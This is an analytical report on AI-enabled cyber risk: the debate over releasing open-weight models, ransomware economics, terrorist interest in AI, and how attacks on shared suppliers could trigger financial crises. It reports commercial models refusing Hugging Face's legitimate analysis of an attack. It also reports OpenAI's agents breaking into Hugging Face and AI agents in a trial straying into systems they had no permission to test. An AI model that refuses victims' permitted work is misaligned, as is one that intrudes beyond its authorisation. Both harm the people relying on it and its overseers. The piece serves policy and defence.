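Critics of open release stress that it is irreversible. A company that finds out about a flaw in a closed model's safeguards can fix it for every user, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in less than three weeks. It can also ban a user or withdraw the model. It can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, told The Next Web that the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly. He argued that hospitals cannot change their tactics within a week, as ransomware gangs can (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

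Supporters of open-weight models reply that defenders need them too, and sometimes need them more than closed ones. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, those models refused, so the company used its own copy of GLM-5.2. The commercial models' safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that has stopped one attack can help stop millions more. Trusted access could solve part of this problem, but only for defenders approved before an attack starts.

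Open-weight models are also much cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, the AI Security Institute paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated the cost of DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compared 26 models on a security benchmark and found that the best open-weight models matched the best closed ones once they had enough turns to finish. A small hospital that could not afford a closed model might be able to afford an open-weight one. Low prices also help criminals, so cost alone does not favour either side of the dispute.

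The arguments for open weights based on research and independence are stronger because attackers gain less from these uses. The AI Security Institute uses open weights for some safety research that it could not do through a company's website. An organisation that runs its own copy of a model can keep its data private and does not have to worry that the supplier will change or withdraw the model. After the June restriction, some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to have AI of its own. The wider economic benefits are harder to show. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that open models probably help people in emerging economies contribute to AI, but acknowledges that direct evidence is limited.

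The hardest question is how much damage an open release does. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, pointed out that GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Mythos Preview and had been public for over a month with little visible harm. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He revisited this argument a few weeks later in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). By 30 October, after a wave of newly disclosed flaws and reported break-ins, he largely stood by it but was nervous about it. He also noted that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack.

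GLM-5.3's release is a poor guide to what would have happened if attackers had had an equally capable model in April. By the time it came out, Glasswing partners had been searching for flaws for about five months, and software makers had been issuing patches at record rates. In April, all those flaws would still have been in the software. The calm after the release was also brief, since the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks began soon afterwards. But older models were good enough for many of those attacks, so the rise might have happened anyway.

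A delayed release could preserve most of what each side wants. If a developer gave defenders a model several months before publishing its weights, they could patch some flaws before criminals got it, and researchers and small organisations would still get an open model. Z.ai's delay was a small step towards this. But a developer that waits may lose users to one that doesn't, and a single early release of an equally capable model ends the defenders' head start.

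## What criminals and terrorists want from a cyber attack

Now that anyone can download a model able to break into a weakly defended network, the danger depends more on what attackers want to do once inside. Most criminals want money, and extortion usually pays best if the victim survives. Terrorists want fear, attention and political change, which they have so far pursued mostly with guns and bombs. But criminals can do damage they never intended, and terrorists mostly avoided serious hacking when it took rare skills.

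### The business of extortion

A ransomware gang makes money because paying the ransom can cost its victim less than going without computers. Suppose a manufacturer loses $200,000 for every day its systems are down, and could rebuild them from backups in 20 days or restore them with the gang's key in five. Paying would save 15 days of losses, or $3 million. If the manager thought the key had only an even chance of working, it would be worth $1.5 million to the company. A manager who expected the company to go under anyway would have no reason to pay.

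Ransomware gangs have a commercial interest in keeping their victims in business and in having a reputation for honouring deals. Many run chat services where victims can negotiate and get help using the decryption key. The threat to publish stolen data also depends on reputation, since nobody would pay for silence if the gang usually published anyway.

Gangs also have reason not to provoke governments, which can arrest members, seize servers and put pressure on states that shelter them. In May 2021 the Conti gang locked the computers of Ireland's health service, then handed over the key without payment about a week later, though it still threatened to publish patients' data. The gang whose attack stopped the Colonial fuel pipeline in the United States that month said it wanted to make money, not cause trouble for society. In December 2022 the LockBit gang apologised for an attack on a children's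 hospital in Toronto, gave the hospital a free key and blamed a partner.

These gestures came after the damage. Even with Conti's key, Ireland's health service took about four months to restore all its servers.

### Where criminal restraint fails

The profit motive that gives a gang reason not to ruin its victims also gives it reason to choose those who can least bear an outage. A hospital will pay more than a furniture shop to get its computers back the same day. Much of the harm also falls on people who have no part in the negotiation, such as patients who miss operations. The gang has no financial reason to avoid harming them unless doing so attracts the police.

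Unlike an extortionist, a thief does not need the victim to survive. Whoever took $6 billion from Binance had a financial interest in the stolen currency keeping its value, but not in the exchange staying in business.

Competition weakens restraint further. Many gangs rent out their ransomware. The gang writes the software, and its partners break into networks and keep most of each ransom. Suppose an attack on a chain of hospitals would earn one partner $2 million, but would add ten percentage points to the chance of a crackdown costing the whole trade $50 million. The added risk would give the trade an expected loss of $5 million. A partner with 2 per cent of the trade would bear only $100,000 of that expected loss, so it would go ahead.

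Retaliation can make matters worse. In December 2023 the FBI seized websites belonging to ALPHV, a gang that rented out its ransomware, and the gang responded by dropping its rule against attacking hospitals. Two months later one of its partners attacked Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims. The company's owner paid a $22 million ransom. The partner complained that ALPHV's operators had kept all the money, and a second gang then demanded payment for the same data.

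Criminals who automate attacks carelessly could hit sensitive targets without meaning to. In 2017 the self-spreading ransomware WannaCry disrupted hospitals across England and earned its makers only about $140,000. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea, but a gang could also release something it cannot control. Although AI agents are more selective than WannaCry was, a criminal running hundreds of them cannot check every target. In the 40-person trial, most participants using AI strayed into systems they had no permission to test. An agent looking for the easiest way in might disable a supplier that runs payroll for a thousand companies, even though a gang that understood the connection would have left that supplier alone.

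No publicly known criminal case has happened this way yet, but the risk grows with the number of attacks even if the attackers' motives stay the same. If one break-in in a thousand accidentally disabled an essential service, 500 break-ins a year would cause such an accident about every two years, and 5,000 would cause about five a year.

Fear of retaliation also depends on the chance of getting caught. Skinner reports that the FBI announced no arrests or charges when it described the autumn's AI-assisted campaigns on 5 December. A lone operator with an agent also has no brand to protect. The criminal who used Claude Code in 2025 extorted healthcare providers and emergency services, which established gangs often claim to spare.

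### Why terrorists have preferred guns and bombs

Terrorist groups adopt new weapons more slowly than their reputation suggests. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) paper by the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian, attributes this to the consequences of failure. A new type of bomb that does not explode wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group. Testing it first gives intelligence services more chances to notice, and few members are scientists or engineers. Guns and several types of bomb are more dependable, and accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the last decade.

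That figure shows what terrorists chose while serious cyber attacks were difficult, and they might choose differently if the attacks became easy. Byman and Subrahmanian themselves describe terrorists as poor inventors but often capable adopters. Islamic State used ordinary social media more effectively than most governments did, and the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba used a drone to drop one of its members into Punjab in 2023. Terrorists usually wait until a technology is on general sale or somebody else has proved that it works. Criminals are now proving that AI agents work, so terrorists' caution is more likely to delay their use of agents than to prevent it.

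Some other sceptical scholars judge a technology's appeal to terrorists by its capability (what it can do for them), its availability (how easily they can get and use it) and its effect (what it achieves physically and in the minds of an audience). The scholars condensed these criteria from two longer checklists that nobody has tested against data, so the criteria can guide judgement about a threat but not measure it.

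The sceptics found that chatbots make propaganda and research more efficient, but saw little evidence that they give terrorists new capabilities. Agents add more capability than chatbots, because they can carry out an intrusion as well as advise on one. AI tools are also cheap and easy to find. Few people are online in some countries that face severe terrorist threats (13 per cent in Chad and under 20 per cent in Mozambique in 2025), but a group needs only a few members with laptops and a connection.

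For terrorists, the main disadvantage of a cyber attack compared with a bomb is its weaker effect. Terrorists attack to be seen, and a stolen database produces no pictures for television. The public may not even realise an attack has happened. Officials attributed most of the autumn's outages at US agencies to technical faults, so a terrorist who had caused one would have struggled to get credit for it. A long failure of payments or electricity would be frightening even without pictures, but much harder to cause.

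The sceptics conclude that cyber attacks by hostile states and organised criminals may be far more dangerous than terrorism that uses generative AI, and deserve more money and attention. They also warn that exaggerating threats does harm. The fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction, for example, helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

### The record of cyberterrorism

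Officials have expected cyberterrorism for more than twenty years. In the early 2000s the CIA identified Hezbollah and Hamas as having the capability and intent to use cyber attacks against critical infrastructure in the United States, according to the security news site The Cipher Brief. President Obama warned in 2009 that al-Qaeda had spoken of wanting to launch a cyber attack on the country. But nobody has yet confidently traced a destructive cyber attack to a terrorist organisation. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Cyber Terrorism. Why it exists, why it doesn’t, and why it will* points out that the idea has been around for decades without a concise definition or rigorous case studies to prove that cyberterrorism exists.

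Islamic State and its sympathisers made the most visible attempts. In November 2014 somebody sent malware to Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently, a group of citizen journalists who criticised Islamic State. *ISIS's Current Cyber Ambitions* (2026), published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reports that the evidence against pro-Islamic State hackers was circumstantial and that officials never identified a culprit. In January 2015 people claiming links to Islamic State took over the Twitter and YouTube accounts of US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East. They posted threats, along with documents that were almost all already public.

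Two months later, a group calling itself the Islamic State Hacking Division published a kill list with the names and addresses of 100 American military personnel. The list was frightening for those named, but War on the Rocks, a defence and security publication, reported that the group had compiled it from public sources without breaking into anything.

The group's next list came from a real intrusion by an outsider. Ardit Ferizi, a Kosovar computer science student in Malaysia, broke into an American company's server in June 2015 and took the details of about 100,000 customers. He picked out 1,351 government and military staff and sent the list to Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who had joined Islamic State in Syria. Hussain published it in August. An American strike killed Hussain later that month, and Malaysian police arrested Ferizi in September. Within weeks of publishing the list, Islamic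 State had lost both Ferizi and the member who knew how to use people with his skills.

Kenneth Yeo Yaoren, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, writes in *When AI Agents Recruit* that the United Cyber Caliphate, active in 2016 and 2017, did little more than deface websites and steal data. A 2017 study found no known terrorist attack that had used computers to cause physical damage, and Yeo thinks this is still largely true.

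Claims of responsibility can be unreliable, as one apparent exception shows. In April 2015 hackers calling themselves CyberCaliphate took the French broadcaster TV5 Monde off the air. This would have been by far Islamic State's most disruptive cyber attack, but French investigators attributed it to Russian hackers known as APT28.

### Inability or lack of interest?

This record could mean that terrorists did not want to carry out serious cyber attacks, or that they could not. The difference matters because AI agents supply skill. A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, listed technological complexity first among its reasons why cyberterrorism is unlikely. If that was the main obstacle, agents are removing it. *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (Klempner, 2026) argues that lack of ability has likewise limited extremists' mass-casualty attacks more than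 lack of motivation has.

Jacobsen's *Cyberterrorism* (2022) gives four reasons why cyberterrorism has not happened, and AI affects them unequally. One is that destructive cyber attacks are harder to develop than conventional ones and less certain to work. AI agents weaken this reason the most. Another is that it is hard to build enough trust online to recruit accomplices, but someone with a good agent may need fewer of them. A third is that people usually become violent by imitating other violent people, whereas hackers get their thrill from solving puzzles. This may matter less when someone who wants the damage can leave the hacking to an agent. The last is that cyber attacks rarely produce spectacular images, and agents do not change that.

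Past cases suggest that some groups have not carried out destructive cyber attacks because they couldn't, while others chose not to. Islamic State welcomed hackers and advertised their work but still achieved little, so it probably lacked the ability. If the CIA was right about Hezbollah and Hamas, they had some ability but held back from destroying American infrastructure for other reasons, perhaps including fear of the response. AI agents would make more difference to a group like Islamic State, which seemed willing to attack.

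The best evidence that a terrorist group would put effort into AI comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, an insurgent movement whose two main factions have killed many thousands of people. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both factions had set up specialist AI units. Foreign jihadists trained selected commanders between 2023 and 2025, and in one case they brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The units managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. Ordinary fighters passed questions up to the units and received answers through the chain of command.

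This partly answers the argument from conservatism. A group that fears failed experiments may value a tool that seems to reduce them, and the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a former fighter as saying, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." But the factions used AI for conventional warfare, such as maintaining weapons, planning raids and reviewing what had gone wrong, and HSToday's account mentions no cyber attacks. The study relies on former members' memories, and Juelich did not measure how much AI had helped or claim that it had enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. The study does show that an insurgent group can organise itself around a new technology within a few years, which matters for what such a group might later do with agents.

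Tests of chatbots are weaker evidence on this point. In July Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, reported in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) that about a third of the answers from 27 leading models would have given an attacker usable help. On 18 November the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, reported that four well-known chatbots had produced viable plans for terrorist attacks, including attacks on the electrical grid (discussed in Juelich, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, 2026).

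Both tests measured how models answer requests, not how many attacks occur or whether a terrorist could use an agent to break into a computer system. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that AI would probably not make attacks more successful but that more attacks would involve it (*Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026)). If Dass is right, a rise in the number of terrorists using AI would not by itself mean the danger had grown.

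### Nihilists, cults and proxies

Groups that depend on popular support have reason to limit the damage they do. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that catastrophic violence can alienate the communities that supply a terrorist group with recruits, money and legitimacy. Byman and Subrahmanian think this restrains even Islamic State from biological attacks that might kill many of its own supporters.

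The restraint is probably weaker for cyber attacks. A disease can spread back to the people who released it, whereas a failure at an American bank may do no direct harm to a village in Syria or Nigeria. It might still harm the village indirectly, because many poor communities live partly on money that relatives send from abroad. But a group could easily overlook this harm or blame somebody else for it.

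People without a community to protect are harder to deter. The FBI uses the term "nihilistic violent extremists" for people who commit crimes mainly out of hatred of society and a wish to make it collapse through chaos. Cults can have similar motives. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with many scientists and engineers among its members, sought biological weapons and released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. Aum had a motive for mass killing that most terrorist groups lack, but even with money, laboratories and trained staff, it killed far fewer people than it hoped to.

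Cyber attacks also suit people who want society to collapse better than people who want to cause mass casualties. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible will usually find a more direct way than breaking into a computer, but shutting down electricity or payments is an obvious goal for someone who hates society as a whole.

States could supply groups with abilities they lack. CSIS discusses Iran, which has capable hackers, long relationships with armed groups across the Middle East and, during its conflict with the United States and Israel, a strong incentive to use both. AI could help Iran find weaknesses in an enemy's systems, which it could then pass to a proxy. Byman and Subrahmanian expect fear of escalation to limit such help. Sponsors generally prefer attacks they can deny and control, and a group with an advanced AI system might develop abilities that its sponsor did not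 anticipate. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore think sponsors are more likely to help proxies with propaganda, disruption and attacks on selected targets than with indiscriminate, catastrophic ones.

That argument is strongest when the sponsor controls the tool. A proxy can already get an open-weight model itself, so the sponsor might provide only training, money and a list of targets. Such help is easier to deny than a shipment of missiles, so fear of retaliation would be less likely to deter the sponsor. A state could also do the hacking itself under a terrorist group's name, as the TV5 Monde attack suggests.

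### A gang, an insurgency and a loner

A ransomware gang of ten people who live comfortably in a country that tolerates them would want its victims to recover and its hosts to stay calm, and would gain nothing from an economic crisis. It would also have the strongest reason of any non-state group to use AI agents heavily, because each successful attack pays for the next. The gang is therefore unlikely to intend large-scale harm, but it has many opportunities to cause it by accident. The attacks on Irish hospitals and Change Healthcare show that people who only want money can cause harm on a national scale.

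An organised insurgent group such as a Boko Haram faction has to fight for territory and feed its soldiers. It already has trained staff, a budget and contacts abroad, and could probably direct its AI unit to hacking if its leaders wanted to. But they might well want money first. CSIS notes that many extremist organisations need money more urgently than exotic weapons, and expects AI to help them mainly with fraud. Spying on soldiers, rivals and critics would also be useful to them. Destroying a distant country's payment system would bring publicity, but it would also divert scarce skilled people from a local war and perhaps provoke a powerful enemy. A group with international ambitions, as Islamic State had, might accept those drawbacks. There is only a weak case that most insurgencies would choose a cyber attack on a whole economy.

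The third attacker is a loner who wants society to collapse. Jacobsen predicted that a future cyberterrorist would resemble the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, a reclusive American mathematician who posted bombs to strangers for 17 years because he hated industrial society. Jacobsen assumed that such a person would have to be antisocial and also teach himself the technical skills, a rare combination. Agents remove much of the need to learn those skills, and capable open-weight models are cheap enough for a loner to run.

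CSIS warns that untrained attackers often fail because of stress, inexperience and poor planning. Some of this applies less to cyber attacks, where the attacker faces no armed response and can try again after failing. But the loner would still have to choose targets whose failure would spread, do lasting damage, and avoid arrest in the meantime. An attack on one water utility could be terrible for its town but leave the national economy almost unaffected. Of these three attackers, the loner has the clearest motive for large-scale harm, gains most from AI and starts with the least ability. There may be very few such people, although one success would be enough for the worst case to occur.

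### How a terrorist capability would show

The absence of attacks so far is less reassuring than it may seem, because the twenty-year record comes almost entirely from a time when serious hacking took specialists. Open-weight models as good as GLM-5.3 have been available only since about September. If five groups now had the means and the will, and each had a 10 per cent chance of carrying out a serious attack in any year, there would still be about an 88 per cent chance of seeing no attack in the first three months. Five years without an attack would be much more reassuring, since there would be only about a 7 per cent chance of that happening.

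Threats, propaganda and talk of AI in extremist chat groups are evidence of interest. To show capability, investigators would need to link a named group to an intrusion that did more than deface a website or copy a list of names. They would need technical traces, seized devices or a developer's records to make that link, because hackers can falsely claim to be jihadists, as those who attacked TV5 Monde appear to have done. They would also need to rule out a state that had supplied the access or done the difficult parts.

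A second success against a different kind of target would be stronger evidence than the first, because an agent may get lucky against a poorly protected system. Islamic State got one real intrusion out of Ferizi. A group that could repeat its success after losing its best technician would have a capability that Islamic State lacked in 2015. To attribute the change to AI, investigators would also want to know what the attackers could do without it. A record of a novice directing an agent from start to finish would be stronger evidence of AI's role than malware on a trained programmer's laptop.

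Some of this evidence could appear before a major attack. Former Boko Haram members revealed the AI units in interviews, and researchers could ask defectors from other groups whether such units had moved from advising fighters to breaking into computers. Developers could publish how many of the accounts they ban for hacking have credible links to terrorist organisations, although *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) found that their main risk frameworks do not treat terrorism as a distinct risk. Those counts would miss anyone running an open-weight model, so the first solid proof may come from a seized computer or a criminal trial.

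## How cyber attacks could cause an economic crisis

A cyber attack can cost billions without threatening an economy. If thieves take $1 billion from a bank with $20 billion in capital, its shareholders lose money, but its customers can still buy groceries. An attack that steals nothing could do more damage if it stopped most of a country's card payments and wages for a week, because otherwise healthy firms might be unable to pay their suppliers. A disruption becomes a systemic event when it spreads until an essential function, such as payments, stops working for the wider economy.

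Officials differ slightly on when a cyber attack would threaten the financial system or the wider economy. The European Union's financial supervisors think the effects could spread to the wider economy if a disruption lasts several days or hits several institutions at once, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026). Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) has a stricter standard, under which attacks would have to be simultaneous, severe and prolonged, and hit either several banks or a supplier that many of them use. An attack that ruined only one bank would probably not meet that standard.

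### From a supplier's computers to the bond market

The International Monetary Fund's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (May 2026) describes how an attack might spread. Weaknesses in shared software and suppliers could let it disrupt many institutions at once. Halted payments, lost confidence, shortages of cash and forced sales of assets could follow. The IMF gave no figures for any of these effects.

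Suppose 20 banks rent their payment software from the same company, and an attacker disables it. All 20 banks stop sending payments at once. Banks that use different software soon have trouble too, because they were counting on money from the 20 to make their own payments.

This part of the chain has happened on a small scale. The Banco de España cites a study by Kotidis and Schreft of a cyber attack on a technology supplier to American banks. The attack disrupted payments and left other banks short of cash, but those banks used their reserves or borrowed, and the disruption spread no further. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimate that if one of the five most active American banks could not send payments, this would affect 38 per cent of the payments network on average.

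By Wednesday, customers of the 20 banks may wonder whether their money is still there. They can't easily withdraw it while the systems are down, so a run is more likely to start when service returns, or at another bank that people think uses the same supplier. Suppose one bank holds €10 billion in cash and its customers ask to withdraw €15 billion. In another study cited by the Banco de España, Gogolin, Lim and Vallascas found that deposits tend to leave small banks after cyber attacks, though on a far smaller scale than in this example.

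The bank now has to find €5 billion, perhaps by selling government bonds quickly. If the sale lowers their price by 4 per cent, the bank loses about €200 million. Other institutions that hold €200 billion of the same bonds lose €8 billion on paper, even though nobody attacked them. Some may have borrowed against their bonds and have to sell too, which lowers the price further. Computer-driven trading could speed this up. Adrian (2026), in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, asks central banks to watch for trading strategies that move together.

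There is less evidence for the later steps from a cyber attack to an economic crisis. Attacks have halted payments and left banks short of cash, and they have probably cost some banks deposits. There is no well-documented case of a cyber attack setting off a wave of forced asset sales.

### Fifty banks and one supplier

A cyber attack could start an economic crisis by making many institutions fail together, which is much more likely when they depend on the same supplier. Suppose that a country has 50 banks, each with a 2 per cent chance of a severe outage in any year. If the outages are independent, it is almost impossible for ten or more banks to have one in the same year. Now suppose that 20 of the banks have a severe outage only when a shared supplier does, and that the supplier also has a 2 per cent chance of one in any year. Each bank's risk is unchanged, but there is now a 2 per cent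 chance each year that all 20 will have an outage together.

| | Average outages a year | Chance of ten or more in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 independent banks, 2% risk each | 1 | About 1 in 20 million |
| 20 of the 50 share a supplier, 2% risk each | 1 | About 1 in 50 |
| 50 independent banks, 10% risk each | 5 | About 1 in 40 |

A supervisor who inspected each bank separately would see no difference between the first two rows. The bottom row shows what could happen if AI agents made every bank five times as likely to suffer an outage, without anyone attacking a supplier. The ten resulting outages would be less dangerous than the failure of the shared supplier, although the two look similar. The outages would be spread over the year, and most would end before the next began, whereas the supplier's 20 customers would all fail on the same morning.

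The European Systemic Risk Board is an EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system. Its paper *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) explains that most past incidents stayed local, and that stability relies on attacks rarely succeeding and seldom overlapping. Cheap, automated attacks could succeed more often and overlap more.

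Banks share a great deal of technology. In November 2025, European regulators named 19 technology companies as critical suppliers to the EU's finance industry (Insurance Journal, *Europe's Markets Watchdog Warns Cyber Threats Are Growing*, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF Note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (June 2026), distinguishes sharing a supplier from sharing software. If a supplier fails, its customers fail with it. Banks that only run the same software have the same flaws, but somebody still has to attack each bank.

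That extra work has protected banks. A gang of ten could not have used one flaw against 20 banks in a weekend, even if all 20 had it. A gang with enough AI agents might be able to, which would make shared software almost as dangerous as a shared supplier. The same reasoning applies to weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Adrian and colleagues therefore think AI threatens financial stability mainly by increasing the scale of attacks, and much less by creating new kinds of attack.

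Defenders can also make many systems fail at once by all installing the same faulty update. In June, the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026), which coordinates national financial authorities, warned that patching "may add to problems if rushed or poorly executed".

### Warnings and analysis

Financial officials began warning about Mythos Preview within days of Anthropic announcing it in April. At meetings in Washington that month, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, called the model "a very serious challenge for all of us". The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* also quoted a European bank executive who thought it was too early to know, since the bank had not yet tested the model. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, said the global financial system was not ready for AI's cyber threats,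 according to The Star's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI-powered threats to global financial system* (2026). These early warnings show how seriously officials took Anthropic's account, but they add little independent evidence.

The IMF's May post and June Note go further by explaining how damage could spread, and they make a reasonable case that this is possible. But neither the post nor the Note's discussion of financial stability gives the likelihood of a crisis or its cost.

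Bailey returned to the subject in August in a letter to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies. The FSB (2026) summarised the letter in a press release that called the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk "the most immediate concern", which in context means the most immediate concern about frontier AI. Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, also warned of a disorderly fall in markets, and the press release mentions war in the Middle East, government debt and investors' heavy borrowing. Muncaster (2026), in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, quotes Bailey as writing, more cautiously than the resulting headlines, that AI may be able "materially to alter the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk".

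The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) raised its rating of the cyber threat from "elevated" to "severe" about a month before it published a formal warning, according to Investment Executive's *Frontier AI is a threat to financial sector*. In *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026), the ESRB calls frontier models a source of systemic risk and expects attackers to benefit more than defenders in the short to medium term. It also warns that the weakest institution could affect the stability of the whole system.

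The ESRB's longer note includes three invented scenarios, and the outcome depends heavily on who is attacking. In one, criminals rob and extort small banks and cryptocurrency firms. Authorities have to wind up or rescue one bank, some cryptocurrency firms go bankrupt, and customers move deposits to larger banks, but the system keeps working. In another, foreign intelligence services quietly collect secrets from large banks. Only the scenario in which a hostile state coordinates attacks on payment and settlement systems ends in systemic damage. Criminals join those attacks, but only after the state deliberately leaks its AI model to them.

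So even the ESRB did not describe a criminal or terrorist group causing a financial crisis by itself. This may be partly because the ESRB stopped collecting data for its note on 1 June, when developers still controlled access to the strongest models. Open-weight models have since caught up with the models of that time, so gangs are no longer as far behind states in the tools they can get. A state would still have more patience, better intelligence about its targets and a stronger reason to attack them all on the same day.

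The Banco de España reached the most sceptical official conclusion in the spring. It found no evidence of an immediate systemic threat and advised against alarmist interpretations. One of its reasons was that only Anthropic had vouched for Mythos Preview's abilities. That is out of date, because the AI Security Institute has since tested that model and stronger ones. The bank's main argument, which does not depend on any particular model, is that isolated attacks are unlikely to threaten the financial system, however skilful they are.

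Later reports show European officials becoming more worried about how well banks could cope, but they don't measure the danger. In November, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported that a European Central Bank (ECB) review had found deficiencies at 92 per cent of lenders and given nearly three-quarters poor scores. A deficiency doesn't mean that a bank has been breached, and because almost every bank had one, the figure does little to show which banks are in danger. On 3 December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies. A day later, *Κίνδυνος τριπλού σοκ για το ευρωπαϊκό χρηματοπιστωτικό σύστημα* (2026), on the Greek news site iefimerida, described a possible "triple shock" to European finance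 after a new warning from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB).

In 2023, before today's AI agents existed, the insurance market Lloyd's of London modelled a hypothetical attack on a major payments system and estimated that it would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. That is well under 1 per cent of the world's output over the period, though the losses would be spread very unevenly. Lloyd's benefits from demand for cyber insurance, and its model assumes that the attack succeeds. The estimate therefore gives some idea of the possible loss but doesn't show that a gang could carry out such an attack.

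### What the worst incidents have cost

Real incidents have cost far less than the Lloyd's scenario.

| Incident | Cause | What stopped | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | An attack on Ukraine by Russian military hackers, which spread abroad | Shipping, drug manufacturing and other businesses in many countries | Over $10 billion worldwide |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | A ransomware attack by criminals | Processing of American medical claims | About $3.1 billion to its owner in 2024 |
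| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A faulty update to security software | About 8.5 million computers, including some at airlines, banks and hospitals | Over $5 billion to Fortune 500 companies |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | An attack, apparently by criminals | Car production for about five weeks | £1.9 billion to the British economy |

The cost estimates cover different kinds of losses, so they are not directly comparable. The US government estimated NotPetya's damage worldwide, while the Change Healthcare figure comes from its owner, UnitedHealth, and leaves out most of the losses at hospitals and clinics. The CrowdStrike estimate, cited by the ESRB, covers only the largest American companies. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that classifies cyber incidents, included Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers and dealers in its estimate. But all of these costs are small relative to the economies affected.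 NotPetya cost roughly 0.01 per cent of the world's output that year, and the attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost about 0.06 per cent of Britain's.

The fall in car production after the cyber attack on Jaguar Land Rover took 0.17 percentage points off British output in September 2025, according to official figures, enough to turn slight growth into a slight decline. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to the company to protect its suppliers. The attack on this one manufacturer reduced national output, but it did not start a run on banks or force anyone to sell bonds.

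The attack on Change Healthcare comes closer to the IMF's chain, although the company is not a bank. When it stopped processing claims, hospitals and clinics across the United States stopped receiving money they had already earned, and some struggled to pay their staff. UnitedHealth advanced them about $9 billion, almost three times what the attack cost UnitedHealth in 2024, which shows how much temporary lending a payments failure can require. Without the advances, otherwise sound clinics might have closed because another company's systems had failed.

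The CrowdStrike outage shows how widely one mistake can spread, and also how much disruption the financial system can absorb. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update in under two hours, though staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. An attacker would try to keep the computers down and might damage the backups too, so an equally widespread outage caused by an attack could last much longer.

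Technical faults have also stopped central payment systems. Adrian and colleagues point to an outage at the Bank of England in 2023 and another in the ECB's TARGET services in February 2025, both of which disrupted core markets. Each lasted hours, and no crisis followed. According to CeFPro Connect, more than half of the incidents that EU financial firms reported were system failures, and only 10 per cent were cyber security incidents. Nearly a third of the incidents began at outside suppliers. Banks therefore get regular practice with short failures, but little with failures that an attacker is deliberately prolonging.

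### Why none has become a financial crisis

The World Economic Forum's *Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns* (2024) quotes the IMF's statement that year that "cyber incidents thus far have not been systemic". This is the best argument against expecting a crisis, and the number of attacks banks have survived gives it some further support. But this record, like the one on cyberterrorism, comes almost entirely from before criminals had capable agents. It is also much stronger evidence against frequent crises than against rare ones. If the chance of a cyber-driven financial crisis had been 10 per cent a year, the probability of going 25 years without one would have been only about 7 per cent. If the chance had been 2 per cent a year, that probability would have been about 60 per cent.

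Banks can absorb some losses because they keep money aside for bad times. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes euro area banks as well placed to absorb shocks, with plenty of cash, capital and profit. It was published in November, a few weeks after the $6 billion Binance theft, which was larger than the estimated cost of the CrowdStrike outage to the Fortune 500. The review also warns that cyber threats and dependence on a few suppliers are increasing operational risk.

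Central banks provide the strongest protection against the later stages of the chain. They can create as much of their own currency as banks need and lend it against good assets. In the invented case, the bank that was €5 billion short could borrow the money overnight instead of selling its bonds, so their price would not fall. But a central bank can't repair a supplier's software. Emergency loans are also less useful to a bank whose computers are down, because it may be unable to pay the people waiting for the money.

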